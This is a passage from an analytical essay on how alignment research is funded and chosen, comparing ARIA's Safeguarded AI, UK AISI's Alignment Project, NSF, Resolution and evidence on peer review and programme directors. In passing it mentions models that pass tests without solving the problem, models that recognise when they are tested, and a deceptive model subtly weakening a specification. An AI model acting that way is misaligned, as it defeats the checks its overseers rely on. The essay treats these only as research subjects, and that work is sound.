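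The case for concentrating funding is clearest for expensive equipment. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that science often advances through resources such as telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and comprehensive databases. If the money for a telescope is split among ten universities, none of them can build one. The same argument plausibly applies to ARIA's common language and proof-checking platform, since many teams would use them and a second version would add little. It does not apply to a theory of how AI systems respond to incentives, because Bergemann and Morris can make progress with a few colleagues and publish each result as they find it.

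### Resolution's $160m

Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 by Geoffrey Irving and others, argues for a large organisation that pursues a portfolio of approaches. It says it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. It brings together part of AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

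Its possible areas include:

- methods for overseeing AI systems that are more capable than their overseers
- learning theory
- "heuristic arguments", which aim at a mechanistic understanding of what a model knows and at estimates of how likely it is to do something very rare
- game theory
- the study of the "personas" that models adopt

A handful of research directors would report to Irving, each with substantial freedom over their own area. This would concentrate funding heavily on one recipient but spread it relatively widely across agendas, the opposite of ARIA's theory grants.

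Resolution brings these areas together because a partial success in one could fill a gap left by a partial success in another. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker system judges. Theorists may be able to show that both debaters do best by being honest, but that result is useless if ordinary training never gets the systems to behave that way. Learning theory might show which behaviour training will reach. In this example, two agendas that were each unsound alone might become sound together, and the funder would gain from paying for both at once.

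Resolution points out that groups which exchange ideas every six months will get very few cycles if superintelligence arrives within a few years. This is a real argument for increasing returns, though it supports close contact more directly than a single employer. Separate groups could talk every week, and ARIA tried to make its theorists cooperate without employing them, but people in one building probably cooperate more reliably.

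Security is a stronger reason to give one organisation a large sum, because much of its cost is fixed. Resolution expects AI companies not to share their newest models with outside groups that can't protect them. Suppose adequate protection costs £2m a year (another invented figure). An organisation with £80m could afford it, but an AISI project could not, even if it spent its entire grant. Funding more such projects would not help, because each would have to pay the same £2m.

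In July 2026 Resolution announced its grant from Coefficient Giving, $108m of it firm and $52m conditional. The two organisations went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

At the exchange rate above, the firm part of the grant is worth about £81m and the full grant about £119m. Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project together come to £86m, or slightly less if we don't double-count whatever ARIA gave to the Alignment Project. So the firm part nearly equals the two British programmes combined, and the full grant would be almost 40% larger. If Resolution divided the firm part equally among the five areas it lists, each would get about £16m, more than ARIA planned for its platform. Resolution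 will probably begin with fewer than five areas, so each could get more.

However, more money doesn't automatically produce more research. Resolution admits that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting people other new organisations need. It also says it will pay well above the norm for non-profits and universities. Some of the grant could therefore raise existing researchers' pay without adding new researchers, and a government fund's £1m would then buy less. Resolution doesn't currently plan to train people who still need much supervision, whereas AISI's and NSF's grants to universities can support that training. The hiring condition on the $52m is a sensible precaution because it lets Coefficient Giving hold back money if Resolution can't hire enough people to use it.

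Computing is less constrained. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the work of proving theorems and running experiments. If early results are good, it says it will prepare to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100m to $150m. If automation makes research cheaper, thresholds could fall. In the worked example, a fall from £20m to £6m would raise the best available chance of success from 49% to 89%, which would favour spreading the money or even waiting. But none of the public programmes could fund an agenda that needs a billion dollars' worth of computing, however they arranged their grants.

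### Counting everybody's money

The worked example's most misleading assumption may be that there are no other funders. Whether an agenda passes its threshold depends on its total funding, not just on what one funder gives it.

In the earlier example with a £20m threshold, spreading £60m over ten agendas achieved nothing. But if other funders already give each of those agendas £14m, an extra £6m brings all ten to the threshold, and the chance of a success is 89%. The funder's grants are the same in both cases, so looking only at the grants can't show whether the money is spread too thinly. Similarly, if another funder has already given an agenda £20m, concentrating another £20m on it adds nothing.

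Coordination matters for the same reason. If two funders with £60m each fully fund the same three agendas, they have a 49% chance of at least one success, the same as one funder alone. If they agree to back three each, with no overlap, the chance rises to 74%. It would also be 74% if each gave £10m to all six agendas, but each grant would then be half the size needed.

Funders acting independently may well choose the same researchers and topics. In *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, Madsen and Aagaard (2020) found that research funding across Denmark was strongly skewed towards a small group of researchers and a very select group of topics. They suggest that funders' overlapping priorities, their emphasis on excellence and a lack of coordination between public and private bodies all contribute. Each funder could believe its own grants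 were balanced while funding across the country was not. Madsen and Aagaard also note that few earlier studies had looked beyond a single funder, so the evidence on grant size is of little use for judging this problem.

The main funders of alignment research overlap heavily. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far and, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, also supported NSF's programme. It is one of the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit that received commitments of over $30m in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Schmidt Sciences supports both FAR.AI and the Alignment Project, and ARIA supports the Alignment Project as well as its own programme. Because so few organisations are involved, they should easily be able to find out what the others are funding, but a mistaken view shared by two or three of them could leave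 a whole agenda without money.

To act on this, a government would need to know total spending on each agenda. The funders' announcements give totals by programme or organisation. Sorting projects into agendas takes some judgement, but even a rough count would help. Resolution lists mechanism design and Scientist AI as promising areas. AISI has already put public money into a project on each, and both may get much more from Resolution. Resolution does not list guaranteed safe AI, so most of that agenda's money may still come from ARIA.

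That doesn't settle where the government should spend its next pound. Mechanism design might be just short of the funding it needs, in which case a small grant could achieve a great deal, while guaranteed safe AI might be far short or might not be sound at all. An agenda's total funding can also mislead if its teams' work doesn't combine. If two teams spend £10m each on incompatible proof languages, neither language has had £20m of work. Before deciding that one more grant would complete a shared tool like this, a government needs to know whether the existing teams are building the same one.

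## Who should choose the research

Someone has to judge whether two teams are building the same tool and whether an unusual proposal has merit. At ARIA, a Programme Director who has published a thesis for the programme makes these judgements. The Alignment Project uses reviewers, a panel and a selection board, and each funder can score proposals by its own criteria. NSF staff take advice from specialists in the applicants' fields.

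Each way of choosing research has a typical mistake. A panel that needs broad agreement may pass over a proposal that two members love and one hates. Specialists may approve excellent work in a field that has little to offer alignment. A Programme Director can be wrong about the thesis, which does the most damage because one person's error would harm every project in the programme and could waste the whole budget. A funder should therefore want good evidence of directors' judgement before relying on it, and most of the existing evidence comes from medicine and energy.

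### How well reviewers predict success

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, list many complaints about peer review, including its cost and its bias towards prestigious applicants and against risky research. But reviewers' scores do help predict a grant's results. Li and Agha (2015), whose work they cite, studied 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded from 1980 to 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions. A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer high-impact papers. The reviewers had evidently noticed something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. The result for high-impact papers is also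 some evidence that reviewers can recognise more than solid, ordinary work.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang et al., 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in this set with scores of 20 or better and found that the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity.

Both results can be true. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is therefore about 44 citations, which is clear across thousands of grants but almost useless for choosing between two proposals, as a panel near its cut-off has to do.

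Both analyses also cover only the grants that NIH funded, so they can't show whether any of the rejected proposals were better. The Alignment Project turned down seven in eight applicants based on a short statement.

### Unusual ideas and close experts

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided part of this problem by running an experiment inside a grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers, some from outside the field, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Nobody knew who had written a proposal or who else was reading it.

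A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but a lot of novelty lowered it. In an earlier version of the work, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) estimated the penalty at 4.5 percentile points of rank for each standard deviation of novelty. The Alignment Project shortlisted only the top 12.6% of its applicants, so a penalty of that size would move a proposal that deserved to be at the 90th percentile down to 85.5 and off the shortlist, while one at the 95th would still get through.

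Adding reviewers doesn't help if they share the same bias, such as one against novel proposals, because averaging only removes errors that differ between reviewers. However, Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. Even if they are, a funder that mainly wants one great success might accept a lower average for a better chance of finding it.

The reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. The pattern fits better with experts seeing more of the flaws than with self-interest. The experts' rankings also seemed more meaningful than those of larger, less expert groups, particularly among the best proposals.

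Reviewers for the Alignment Project might mark down an economist's proposal for being unusual, but those who know little economics might also miss its weaknesses. An alignment researcher's conventional proposal could be judged more harshly by a reviewer who knows where such projects go wrong. Funders running a broad call therefore can't safely compare raw scores across disciplines, and it is hard to predict whom the errors will favour.

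### When directors overrule reviewers

ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research, provides unusually good evidence about directors. Its Program Directors choose the projects, but the agency also collects outside experts' scores for every full proposal. This let Goldstein and Kearney compare the directors' choices with those the scores alone would have selected. Their data covered 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with about three reviews each, and 165 finished projects that had received $393m.

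Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each funded proposal would have been chosen on average score alone. In a programme that funded nine proposals, for example, it had to be among the nine with the highest average scores. Across all the finished projects, 55% would not have been chosen this way. The directors still paid some attention to the scores, because the figure would have been closer to 69% if they had ignored them completely.

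ARPA-E's directors seemed to want a proposal to have a champion among its reviewers. They tended to fund proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another gave a low score. Suppose one proposal of this kind gets scores of 5, 4 and 1, while another proposal gets 3.5 from all three reviewers. The second has the higher average and the higher minimum, but the first has the highest single score. The directors were also more likely to fund proposals that reviewers called "creative", but Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 such words, so this result could be luck.

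The table compares finished projects that had low average scores with the other finished projects. The differences control for programme, organisation type and award size. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the standard errors that Goldstein and Kearney report.

| Result by the end of the study | All finished projects | Difference for low-scoring projects, in percentage points | Approximate range |
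|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Some commercial progress, such as private funding | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the directors got more creative and uncertain projects without significantly worse short-term results. With only 165 projects, the estimates are too imprecise to be sure about the short-term results. The low-scoring projects could have been much worse at producing papers, or somewhat better.

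Equal results also have two possible explanations. The directors may have been good at finding hidden strengths in low-scoring proposals, or the scores may have predicted papers and patents so poorly that anyone could have ignored them without harm. To know which is right, we would need to know how the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected would have turned out, but ARPA-E didn't fund them.

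The study is a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, and Kearney discloses that he invests with a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies. Still, the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) also describes the directors' wide autonomy as important to the agency's chances of success.

The evidence on DARPA, which ARPA-E copied, is weaker. Most of it is qualitative, according to Goldstein and Kearney, and concerns how DARPA's managers run their programmes more than how they choose projects. Defenders of DARPA's approach often cite its part in creating the internet and GPS, and HACMS is another good example. But a list of successes doesn't show how often managers were wrong, or whether a panel would have funded the same work.

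A funder can also give reviewers some of a director's freedom. The IFP, an American think tank, recommends trying "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer get a proposal funded even if the others dislike it. This would suit the Alignment Project well, since many people would still share the choice but one of them could back a strange idea. According to ExecutiveGov, ARPA-E runs both focused programmes and an open model, and in the focused programmes colleagues challenge a director's idea several times before the director pitches it to the agency.

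### From batteries to alignment

ARPA-E's directors can test their choices more directly than ARIA's could. One ARPA-E programme aimed for electric-car batteries that stored at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. A director who backed the wrong chemistry would find out by measuring a battery. Alignment researchers can sometimes measure progress, but they have no accepted test of whether a method will still work on a much more capable system, so a director's or panel's mistake could go uncorrected for years.

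Using ARPA-E to defend ARIA's design has a more basic problem. The battery programme set a target and then funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium, so it could still succeed if its director was wrong about any one of these. Safeguarded AI's original thesis set the approach as well as the target. Goldstein and Kearney studied how directors choose among proposals after setting a programme's goals. Their results give some support to letting ARIA's director choose the teams, but provide almost no evidence about whether one person should choose the agenda.

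The NIH results probably apply even less well to alignment. An NIH committee can draw on a large field with settled standards for a competent experiment, and citations are at least a rough sign that other researchers found the work useful. Alignment has few experienced researchers, many of whom already favour an agenda, so citations are a poorer guide to how useful the work is.

Boudreau and colleagues' results are more relevant because their experiment covered the first stage of a competition, when reviewers judge short descriptions of new ideas. The Alignment Project made most of its rejections at the same stage. The experiment used reviewers from one medical school and covered a single area of disease, so its exact numbers may not apply to alignment, but unfamiliar ideas should be at least as hard to judge there.

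In a young field, I expect reviewers to be more useful for catching technical errors than for deciding which research agendas deserve money.

A director can fill that gap only by making a bet that nobody can check for some time, which makes it more important that outsiders can see how the director decided.

### ARIA's exemption from freedom-of-information law

Anyone can request information from most British public bodies, which must provide it unless an exemption applies. AISI is part of a government department, so it has to answer such requests. Parliament excluded ARIA from this requirement.

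The government explained why it would exempt ARIA from freedom of information law in a policy statement of March 2021, which the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2022) quotes. Ministers said they would remove the burden of handling requests because ARIA would be a small body with "minimal administrative capacity". They also said ARIA would publish information about its work on its own initiative. In January 2022, the House of Lords voted by 134 to 126 against making ARIA subject to the law.

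The business department refused a request for the evidence behind ARIA's exemption from freedom-of-information law, and the ICO, which regulates information rights, ordered it to release the information. The ICO also saw an apparent contradiction in the government's position, because ministers had modelled ARIA on DARPA, which has always been subject to freedom-of-information law.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, defended the exemption again in July 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025). Another peer had suggested that someone could use AI to produce 100,000 questions in half an hour. Vallance accepted this was possible and said requests can place a very large burden on a small organisation.

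ARIA had 86 staff in March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). But it had committed over £500m, or about £6m for each member of staff, and the public's interest in a body depends more on its spending than on its headcount. The law already lets public bodies refuse freedom of information requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. The civic-technology charity mySociety adds, in *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022), that existing exemptions for research and confidential information work well enough for similar bodies. The government's reason would justify some help with the workload, but it is a weak reason for a complete exemption.

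ARIA must still answer requests for environmental information, which come under separate rules. In August 2024 two journalists asked about its climate-measurement projects. ARIA twice replied that this was not environmental information, and released it only after the regulator disagreed, according to Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025). In a later case, the ICO accepted that ARIA had no further information to give about its climate-cooling programme, after ARIA had released the project proposals (*Advanced Research & Invention Agency*, 2026). These rules probably wouldn't help someone who wanted to know why Dalrymple preferred one mathematician to another.

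Journalists and politicians can still put pressure on ARIA. *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* (Amin and Wichers) reported that it had given over £50m to American technology companies and venture capital projects. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK, and that its contracts protect the benefits to the country. After pressure from the Lords, its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, said that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility" (*Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, Times Higher Education, 2026). This kind of scrutiny works best on questions about who got the money. Outsiders would find it much harder to ask whether a director ignored a good objection to the thesis.

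### Companies that pay for research on their products

The Alignment Project has a different problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft support it and its grantees study the kind of AI system that these companies build or sell. A company has good reason to welcome research that makes its models more reliable, but less reason to welcome a finding that its safety tests don't work.

According to Business Today, OpenAI said its money neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one. The timing makes this believable, because OpenAI announced the grant about three months after AISI was due to choose the projects. Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the fund's backers, administers the grant.

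But OpenAI can speak only for itself. UK AISI's guidance allowed funders to score applications, with no exception for AI companies. Anthropic had been a funder from the start, so it could have scored proposals about its own products or a competitor's. There is no evidence that it did, and the guidance doesn't explain how much a funder's score would count.

A donor can also influence a fund without scoring proposals. If AISI wants OpenAI's help with another round, its staff might avoid a proposal that would embarrass the company, even if nobody asked them to. AISI did fund the Tübingen team's work on models that recognise tests, which could be awkward for any company that relies on those tests. That grant suggests donors have not kept out every unwelcome subject, but one grant can't show that they have no influence.

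NSF handled this better by letting its partners watch the review but not make the decisions. AISI could keep the money and do the same for companies, or publish which funders scored proposals and whether their scores changed any result.

ARIA has links to AI companies as well. Its external advisers include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and its board includes Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company. They advise or oversee the whole agency, and nothing suggests that they choose Safeguarded AI's projects.

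### The same people and funders

ARIA's and AISI's judgements are not fully independent. The two signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025, the month the Alignment Project opened with ARIA among its backers. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* still listed ARIA as a supporter in February 2026. As a funder, ARIA could also score proposals, and it might have used its scores to support more work on mathematical guarantees, or to back ideas that its own programme had no room for.

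The main drawback of funds sharing reviewers, even when everyone acts in good faith, is that applicants get fewer independent chances. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of rejecting a sound but unusual idea. If three funds use separate reviewers whose errors are independent, the chance that all three reject it is 0.8³, or about 51%. If all three rely on the same reviewer, the chance is still 80%.

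Fisher's career shows how small this field is. She created HACMS at DARPA, and in February 2026 she became head of ARIA, whose AI programme had taken HACMS as a model. She is unusually well qualified to judge whether a proof is worth having, and she may also be more sympathetic to formal verification than a chief executive from another field would be. She arrived too late to have influenced ARIA's original choice of agenda.

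Yoshua Bengio's roles overlap more directly. He became Safeguarded AI's scientific director in 2024. In February 2026, when the Alignment Project announced its grants, Computer Weekly reported that he was on the fund's advisory board. LawZero, the non-profit he founded, was among the recipients. ARIA's list of the Safeguarded AI team in mid-2026 doesn't include him, but it covers the core staff, so it doesn't show when he left the role or whether he left before he began advising AISI.

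Holding these positions is not evidence of wrongdoing. Computer Weekly describes the advisory board as leading the project, but under AISI's guidance a panel and the funders make the final assessment, and no source reports that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. A funder that wants both his advice and to support his research will have this conflict whatever he does.

AISI's main guidance contains no procedure for applying its rule on reviewers' conflicts of interest. Under ARPA-E's procedure, when a director has a conflict over a proposal, another director runs the review and manages the project if it wins. Banning everyone with a connection would be a mistake in alignment research, because it would exclude many of the people who understand the proposals. AISI could instead publish who stepped aside from which decisions, so that outsiders could check whether anyone did so for the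 LawZero grant.

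## Whether the funder can change course

AI has changed so much since 2024 that even a good choice of research from that year may need revising. Safeguarded AI was especially vulnerable because every part of it served one thesis, and it has changed the most. Between November 2025 and May 2026, ARIA cancelled the programme's largest award, replaced the programme director and set a new aim. AISI and NSF have mostly changed course by not repeating their calls.

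### The cancelled £18m award

ARIA was advertising the main machine-learning award by 27 June 2025, the date on DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). By November the deadline for bids was close, and Dalrymple no longer thought the award was worth making. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded his expectations. He was responding to four or five models, so one surprising release would not have changed his mind.

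The winning team would have spent two years giving AI systems the skills that Safeguarded AI needed, such as drafting world models and finding proofs. Dalrymple now expected AI companies' ordinary models to acquire many of these skills soon, without ARIA's help. If he was right, the £18m would have bought something that everyone could get elsewhere by the time the team finished.

By Dalrymple's account, four people decided to stop the competition in two conversations. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, who was then the programme's Technical Specialist, that he would probably select no team. It hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the competition so late. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

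Some evidence suggests he was right about proofs. In May 2026 ARIA cited a benchmark of 12,504 tasks in which a language model must write a program that provably meets a precise specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, all systems for writing code with proofs. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann adds that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

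These results are much weaker evidence about world models, because the benchmark supplies the specification, and "you get the original file back" is an easy requirement to state. A model that can do both tasks might still be bad at describing an electricity grid, which was also part of the cancelled work.

Dalrymple did not say in the interview what became of the teams that had been preparing bids. ARIA had budgeted only £1m for their preparation, under 2% of the programme's budget, so keeping the option to cancel cost it little. Cancellation probably cost the bidders more, because any commitment from another funder that depended on ARIA's award would have lapsed. A funder that cancels this late may also find good teams less willing to bid next time.

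### The end of the industrial pilots

ARIA next changed the applications area. In 2026 it dropped a planned call, budgeted at £8.4m, for working products and pilots in industries such as energy. The existing first-phase teams could finish their work, and ARIA considered extending the work of a few.

ARIA had wanted the pilots to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This made most sense if developers might keep the riskiest systems off the open market, and ARIA changed course because it concluded that they would not. If anyone can already use a powerful general-purpose model, offering a safer, more restricted service does little to reduce the danger from that model.

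The two cancelled items came to £26.4m. That is almost half of the £53.9m that ARIA had planned to spend through its original calls.

### A new director and a new aim

By the end of April 2026, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as Programme Director. Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years and stayed on as Technical Advisor. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, so he stepped down at about the normal time. ARIA said only that he had decided to change roles after launching the programme and establishing its technical foundations, without connecting the move to the cancellations.

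ARIA presents fixed terms as a way to bring in new people and ideas. Ammann's appointment is a poor example, because she had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began, had taken part in the conversation that ended the £18m award, and had co-authored the 2024 paper defending guaranteed safe AI. Her experience must have made the handover easier, but it also made her unlikely to question whether ARIA should have backed this agenda.

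In the thesis Ammann published in May, ARIA moved the £18m into the mathematical toolkit. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to improve "societal resilience", which means making the systems people depend on harder to break.

The new aim is easier to achieve in one respect. Dalrymple's original plan worked only if all rival developers held back, whereas a more secure water system protects its users even if nobody else acts. But the new aim protects against less, since a secure water system does not stop a reckless developer from building an AI system that causes harm in some other way.

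Ammann wants to redesign the toolkit around AI agents, because today's proof software is designed for people. She proposes something like a database of programs, specifications and proofs. Many agents would each work on their own copy, try different routes to a proof and then merge the results. The database could reject any change that lacked a valid proof. Anyone could then rely on a stored theorem, as long as the checking program and its basic axioms were sound. The database would recheck only what a change affected, so agents would not have to wait for a full recheck.

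Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will also train their models with the toolkit, which ARIA will release as open source. Models sometimes learn to pass a programmer's tests without solving the problem. This is harder with a proof checker because the proof has to cover every case, but a model could still exploit a badly written specification.

This is an awkward change from the secrecy ARIA had planned for the machine-learning team, although ARIA always meant the toolkit itself to be open. It now wants the toolkit to make the leading companies' models better at formal reasoning, a skill that has uses besides safety. Dalrymple's forecast is a partial defence. If the models will improve at formal reasoning anyway, ARIA adds little to the risk, and the benefit to defenders may be larger.

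### Eight-week sprints

Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application and explains why in her SoTA letter. AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers and defenders about equally. But defenders then have to fix each flaw and install the fix on systems that can't easily be switched off, which gives attackers time to exploit it. If a team proves that a component has no flaws of a certain kind, attackers have none of that kind to find. Ammann admits that getting the specification right for a real system is hard.

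In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for this work. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", with £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build important software components and prove that they were secure. One "red team", with £2m to £3m, would attack all the components, and no organisation could both build and attack.

The work runs in eight-week sprints. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks. A red team, which can watch the work throughout, then spends a week trying to break it and writes a report. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA. A project starting as planned on 1 September 2026 could complete eight sprints before the end of November 2027. ARIA expects teams of two to four people to spend an average of up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. Over eight sprints, that is up to £1.6m, or around half of a typical award.

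A successful attack shows a blue team within weeks that it made a mistake, and the team can choose an easier or harder target for the next sprint. Surviving an attack is less informative because the red team has one week per sprint to cover all the teams' systems, whereas the HACMS red team had six weeks with the quadcopter after its software had been rebuilt. The current red team does have much better tools, though.

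ARIA estimates that solving the problem would be worth at least £1tn a year worldwide. The estimate covers what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data that makes software misbehave. ARIA puts these at 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, after excluding phishing, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers. The £1tn is best read as the size of the problem, because saving that much would require verified software nearly everywhere and attackers who did not switch to phishing.

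ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. It had planned for at most seven teams, and eight awards at the minimum of £2.5m would use the whole £20m. Yet a rolling call for more blue teams opened on 4 September, again offering £2.5m to £3.5m each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Either the first awards were smaller than planned or ARIA has found more money.

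The programme's overall budget is also hard to follow. The parts of the original calls that ARIA did not cancel came to £27.5m, which with £18m for the toolkit and £20m for cybersecurity makes £65.5m, or £6.5m more than the headline budget of £59m. Some of the earlier work may have cost less than planned, or the two later figures may overlap. ARIA does not have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so an outsider can't use one to find out.

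ARIA set 31 October as the first cut-off for the rolling call and planned to tell applicants the result on 30 November. It expected to make only a few awards and said it might make none in a given round. ARIA had intended from the start to keep accepting applications, so the rolling call is not another change of plan. But little time remains for large changes. A team that starts in January 2027 gets eleven months, enough for five sprints. Ammann is considering another applications call in 2027, and anyone funded through it would have even less time unless ARIA extended the programme.

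### Is it still alignment research?

Most of the cybersecurity work is not alignment research. A proof that a web browser handles memory correctly protects its users from criminals, foreign governments and rogue AI systems, but it does not change how any AI system behaves.

The work on containing AI agents is an exception, because it helps with AISI's question of how to stop a dangerous action that a system attempts. The distinction between containment and ordinary security can be subtle. In the case of the Australian health website, a verified barrier around OpenAI's training environment would have been containment and one around the website would have been ordinary security, although either might have stopped the attack.

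Parts of the toolkit also count as alignment research. Ammann wants an interface that lets a few people supervise many AI agents by directing their attention to the decisions that matter and revealing hidden assumptions. Many alignment researchers work on this problem. But the programme also relies on other people's alignment research. In the thesis, Ammann writes that how much AI can help with proofs depends partly on how aligned and reliable it is. ARIA will therefore watch whether alignment methods keep working, and whether it can assume that the leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. A proof checker would catch a false proof from a deceptive model, but not a specification that the model had subtly weakened while helping a person write it.

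Dalrymple also planned to spend money on electricity grids and clinical trials, so the original programme was not purely about alignment either. The link to alignment was the hope that a successful demonstration would persuade developers to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. ARIA still hopes to change what people in AI safety and government think is possible, but it no longer expects timely agreement on gatekeepers, so the link is now much weaker.

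The programme's labels have moved in the same direction. In June 2026 ARIA listed the programme under "Mathematics for Safe AI", and ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere". In MATS's *Nora Ammann*, Ammann describes her work as AI assurance and civilisational resilience. The cybersecurity call alone equals a third of the £59m, so a government that counts the whole sum as alignment funding overstates its alignment spending, though the money may still be well spent.

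### What happened to the broad calls

A funder running a broad call can change course mainly in the next round, by setting new priorities and giving more to whatever has gone well. In March 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported that a second round of the Alignment Project was likely to open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute was saying on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change.

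Staffing is one possible explanation. Irving and others from the alignment team left to start Resolution, announced in June, and the 60 existing projects already need people to check milestones and advise researchers. The only evidence for this explanation is that the timing fits. Money could also have been short, in which case the Treasury's extra £120m for AISI may help.

AISI's other grant schemes are not replacements for the Alignment Project. AISI's *Grants* lists a Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and a set of 20 grants on the risks AI poses to society's infrastructure. Both began before the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund's maximum grant is a fifth of the Alignment Project's, and the fund concentrates on security problems such as misuse and attacks on safeguards.

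Without another round, AISI can't use what it learns from the first 60 projects to choose later ones. More than 700 rejected applicants, including people from other disciplines who may have first thought about alignment in order to apply, also can't reapply to the same fund. NSF handled this better by setting two deadlines at the outset and sending rejected applicants their reviews. It then archived the programme, and the later American money went into AI Forge, which has different rules and a different list of problems.

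AI Forge has the simplest way of staying flexible. Its projects are short and DARPA regularly revises its list of challenges, so it can change direction by letting projects end. Short projects would be a poor fit for Silverstein and Ganguli's work on training if they needed two years to find out whether their method works on large models.

### Would a committee have spent the £18m?

Dalrymple says he already expected to reject every bid, so cancelling early mainly spared people the work of finishing and judging the applications. This weakens any claim by supporters of ARIA's design that a director saved £18m that a committee would have spent, because a committee can also reject every bid.

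However, a committee might not have wanted to cancel the call. Reviewers are usually asked to find the best proposals, and the bids for the £18m may have been excellent answers to what ARIA had asked for in June. But it was no longer clear that the work was worth asking for. Dalrymple could act on that because he was responsible for the whole programme and could see another use for the money. Managers of a broad call can also cancel it, but they have less reason to when only one of its many subjects has become outdated.

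ARIA moved the £18m to another part of the same agenda rather than saving it. Dalrymple and Ammann had good reasons to prefer the toolkit to the machine-learning team, but there is no sign that they compared it with interpretability or with AISI's queue of reviewed proposals. When ARIA cancelled the award, it said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Dalrymple had spent five years developing that vision, so he was unlikely to conclude otherwise.

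A critic could fairly object that ARIA put £59m behind a single thesis whose forecasts were out of date in less than two years. ARIA was wrong about how fast AI would improve, who would have access to it, and probably how soon rivals might agree to restrain themselves. But the thesis's central technical idea, that people can trust an AI system's work if it comes with a proof they can check, is not out of date. Faster progress in AI has if anything made it more practical, by making proofs easier to find.

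Events can overtake a broad call too. Only two of NSF's first 11 projects were mainly about generative or general-purpose AI, and some of the grants could run for four years. Even if NSF would choose differently today, it can't easily turn a team that studies small autonomous vehicles into one that studies language models. Fewer people notice this than when a focused programme is overtaken, because each project continues and the funder doesn't have to explain a change of plan publicly.

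The cancellation is therefore good evidence for letting a director redirect money that nobody has received yet, but much weaker evidence for letting a director choose the agenda. Dalrymple changed the method and never had to consider giving up the idea. A harder test would be whether a director would conclude that the whole approach was failing and return the remaining money.

### Stopping projects that have started

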